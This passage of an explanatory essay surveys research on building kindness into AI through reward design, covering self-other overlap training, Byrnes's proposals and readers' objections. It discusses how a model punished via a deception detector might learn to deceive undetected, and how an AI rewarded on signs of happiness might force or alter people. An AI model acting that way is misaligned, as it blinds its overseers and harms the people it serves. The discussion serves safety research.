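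Tennant and her colleagues found that rewards of this kind could change the model's strategy, including one it had learned from selfish rewards, and that some of what it learned carried over to similar games. One advantage of the method is that anyone can read the reward and see what it encourages. But most kind and unkind acts are not as easy to label as cooperation or betrayal in a game. The reward is also behaviorist, because it depends only on the model's moves and not on what produces them.

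### Sharing another's state

Other researchers have tried to connect one agent's welfare to another's. Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man simulated agents that needed food to stay in good condition. The agents fed a hungry partner when the partner's condition affected their own, but not when they could only observe it.

In an invented example, an agent can eat a piece of food, which would raise its own condition by 1, or give it to a starving partner, which would raise the partner's by 3. If the agent's reward includes a share w of its partner's gain, giving earns 3w and eating earns 1, so it should give whenever w is more than one third. If w is zero, the agent has no reason to share, even if it knows exactly how hungry its partner is.

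The simulation is evidence against the strongest version of Millidge's argument, but the evidence is weak because the agents were far simpler than animals with a rich model of the world. The simulation also supports Byrnes's claim that understanding someone's need is different from wanting to relieve it.

A simulated agent can have direct access to its partner's condition, but nobody can give an AI the same access to a person's, so it would have to judge how people feel from their faces, voices or words. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* warns that an AI rewarded on the basis of these judgments could score well by forcing people to show signs of happiness, or by altering them so that they did. Someone who likes to see her friends smile feels a milder form of this temptation when she would rather not hear about their troubles.

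Self-other overlap training works on a model's internal activity instead. Developers give the model pairs of similar sentences, one about itself and one about somebody else, and train it to process the two more similarly. A team at AE Studio reported that this made language models deceive people less often in simple tests.

The method trains the model to have the overlap that Millidge expected to arise naturally. Byrnes's objection to Millidge suggests two problems with this. If the model can still tell itself from others, later training can teach it to treat itself and others differently again, just as the girl in the earlier example learned that her friend's hugs brought her nothing. If the model can't tell itself from others, it will be bad at helping, since it needs to know that the user is the one with the peanut allergy. Less deception is also a fairly narrow result, because an honest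 assistant may not care how anybody fares. And it is unclear whether a language model has any welfare of its own for the overlap to extend to others.

### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes wants researchers to treat the choice of reward as a field of its own. His example in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games. It becomes very good at winning if it gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and very good at losing if the signs are swapped. The reward is a tiny part of the program, but it determines what the program learns to do. Byrnes says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximize it.

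He mainly suggests studying how human social rewards work and then looking for a version that suits machines, though he doesn't claim to know the right reward for a powerful AI, or even that one exists. If human social rewards depend on beliefs, as he thinks, developers would need to connect an AI's reward to what is going on inside it.

Most safety researchers consider it a very bad idea to train today's language models on their internal activity, and Byrnes agrees. Suppose developers find a pattern of activity that appears when a model is planning to deceive someone, and they punish the model whenever they detect it. The model may become more honest, but it may also learn to represent deception in a way that the detector misses. The developers would then lose their best way of noticing the problem.

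*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* explains why Byrnes thinks brains largely avoid this trap. On his account, brains store beliefs and desires separately, and reward directly updates only the desires. When a woman believes her friend is suffering, the punishment that follows changes what she wants but doesn't directly change her belief. A language model has no such division, so training that changes what it tends to do can also change how it represents the facts.

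A week after publishing the piece, Byrnes added that the division gives less protection than he had said. Suppose an AI already has two ways of deceiving people, and only one sets off the detector. Punishing that one won't directly create the other, but if the AI happens to try the other and isn't punished, it will learn to use it more often.

One of Byrnes's readers suggested that the human system works simply because an idea of other people's feelings is useful for so many other purposes that the brain has to keep it accurate. Byrnes answered that the idea can remain accurate while losing its connection to reward. He thinks this happens to some autistic adults who have learned to avoid overwhelming social reactions, and who can know that someone is angry without the usual emotional reaction. Another reader accepted that the brain might use such a scheme for moving objects around, but doubted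 that it has one for anything as complicated as caring about other people's states of mind.

A third reader proposed artificially dividing a language model so that rewards based on its internal activity could change only the parts responsible for its desires. This would imitate the arrangement Byrnes describes, but the reader admitted that such parts may not exist and that creating them might make the model less capable.

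Even a faithful copy of the human circuit might not make an AI kind to humans. Developers could improve the circuit by setting its friend-or-enemy switch permanently to "friend", so that the AI never took pleasure in anyone's suffering. But Byrnes worries that an AI that had never felt spite might misread it in people, because the circuit he describes uses the agent's own feelings to recognize those of others. An AI also wouldn't grow up in a human body, among people who learn at the same speed as it does.

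Another problem with Approval Reward is that people want approval only from those who matter to them. One reader pointed out that we don't care whether birds approve of our lunch, and wondered whether a powerful AI would care any more about our approval. Byrnes replied that this can't be settled without a much more detailed plan for building such an AI.
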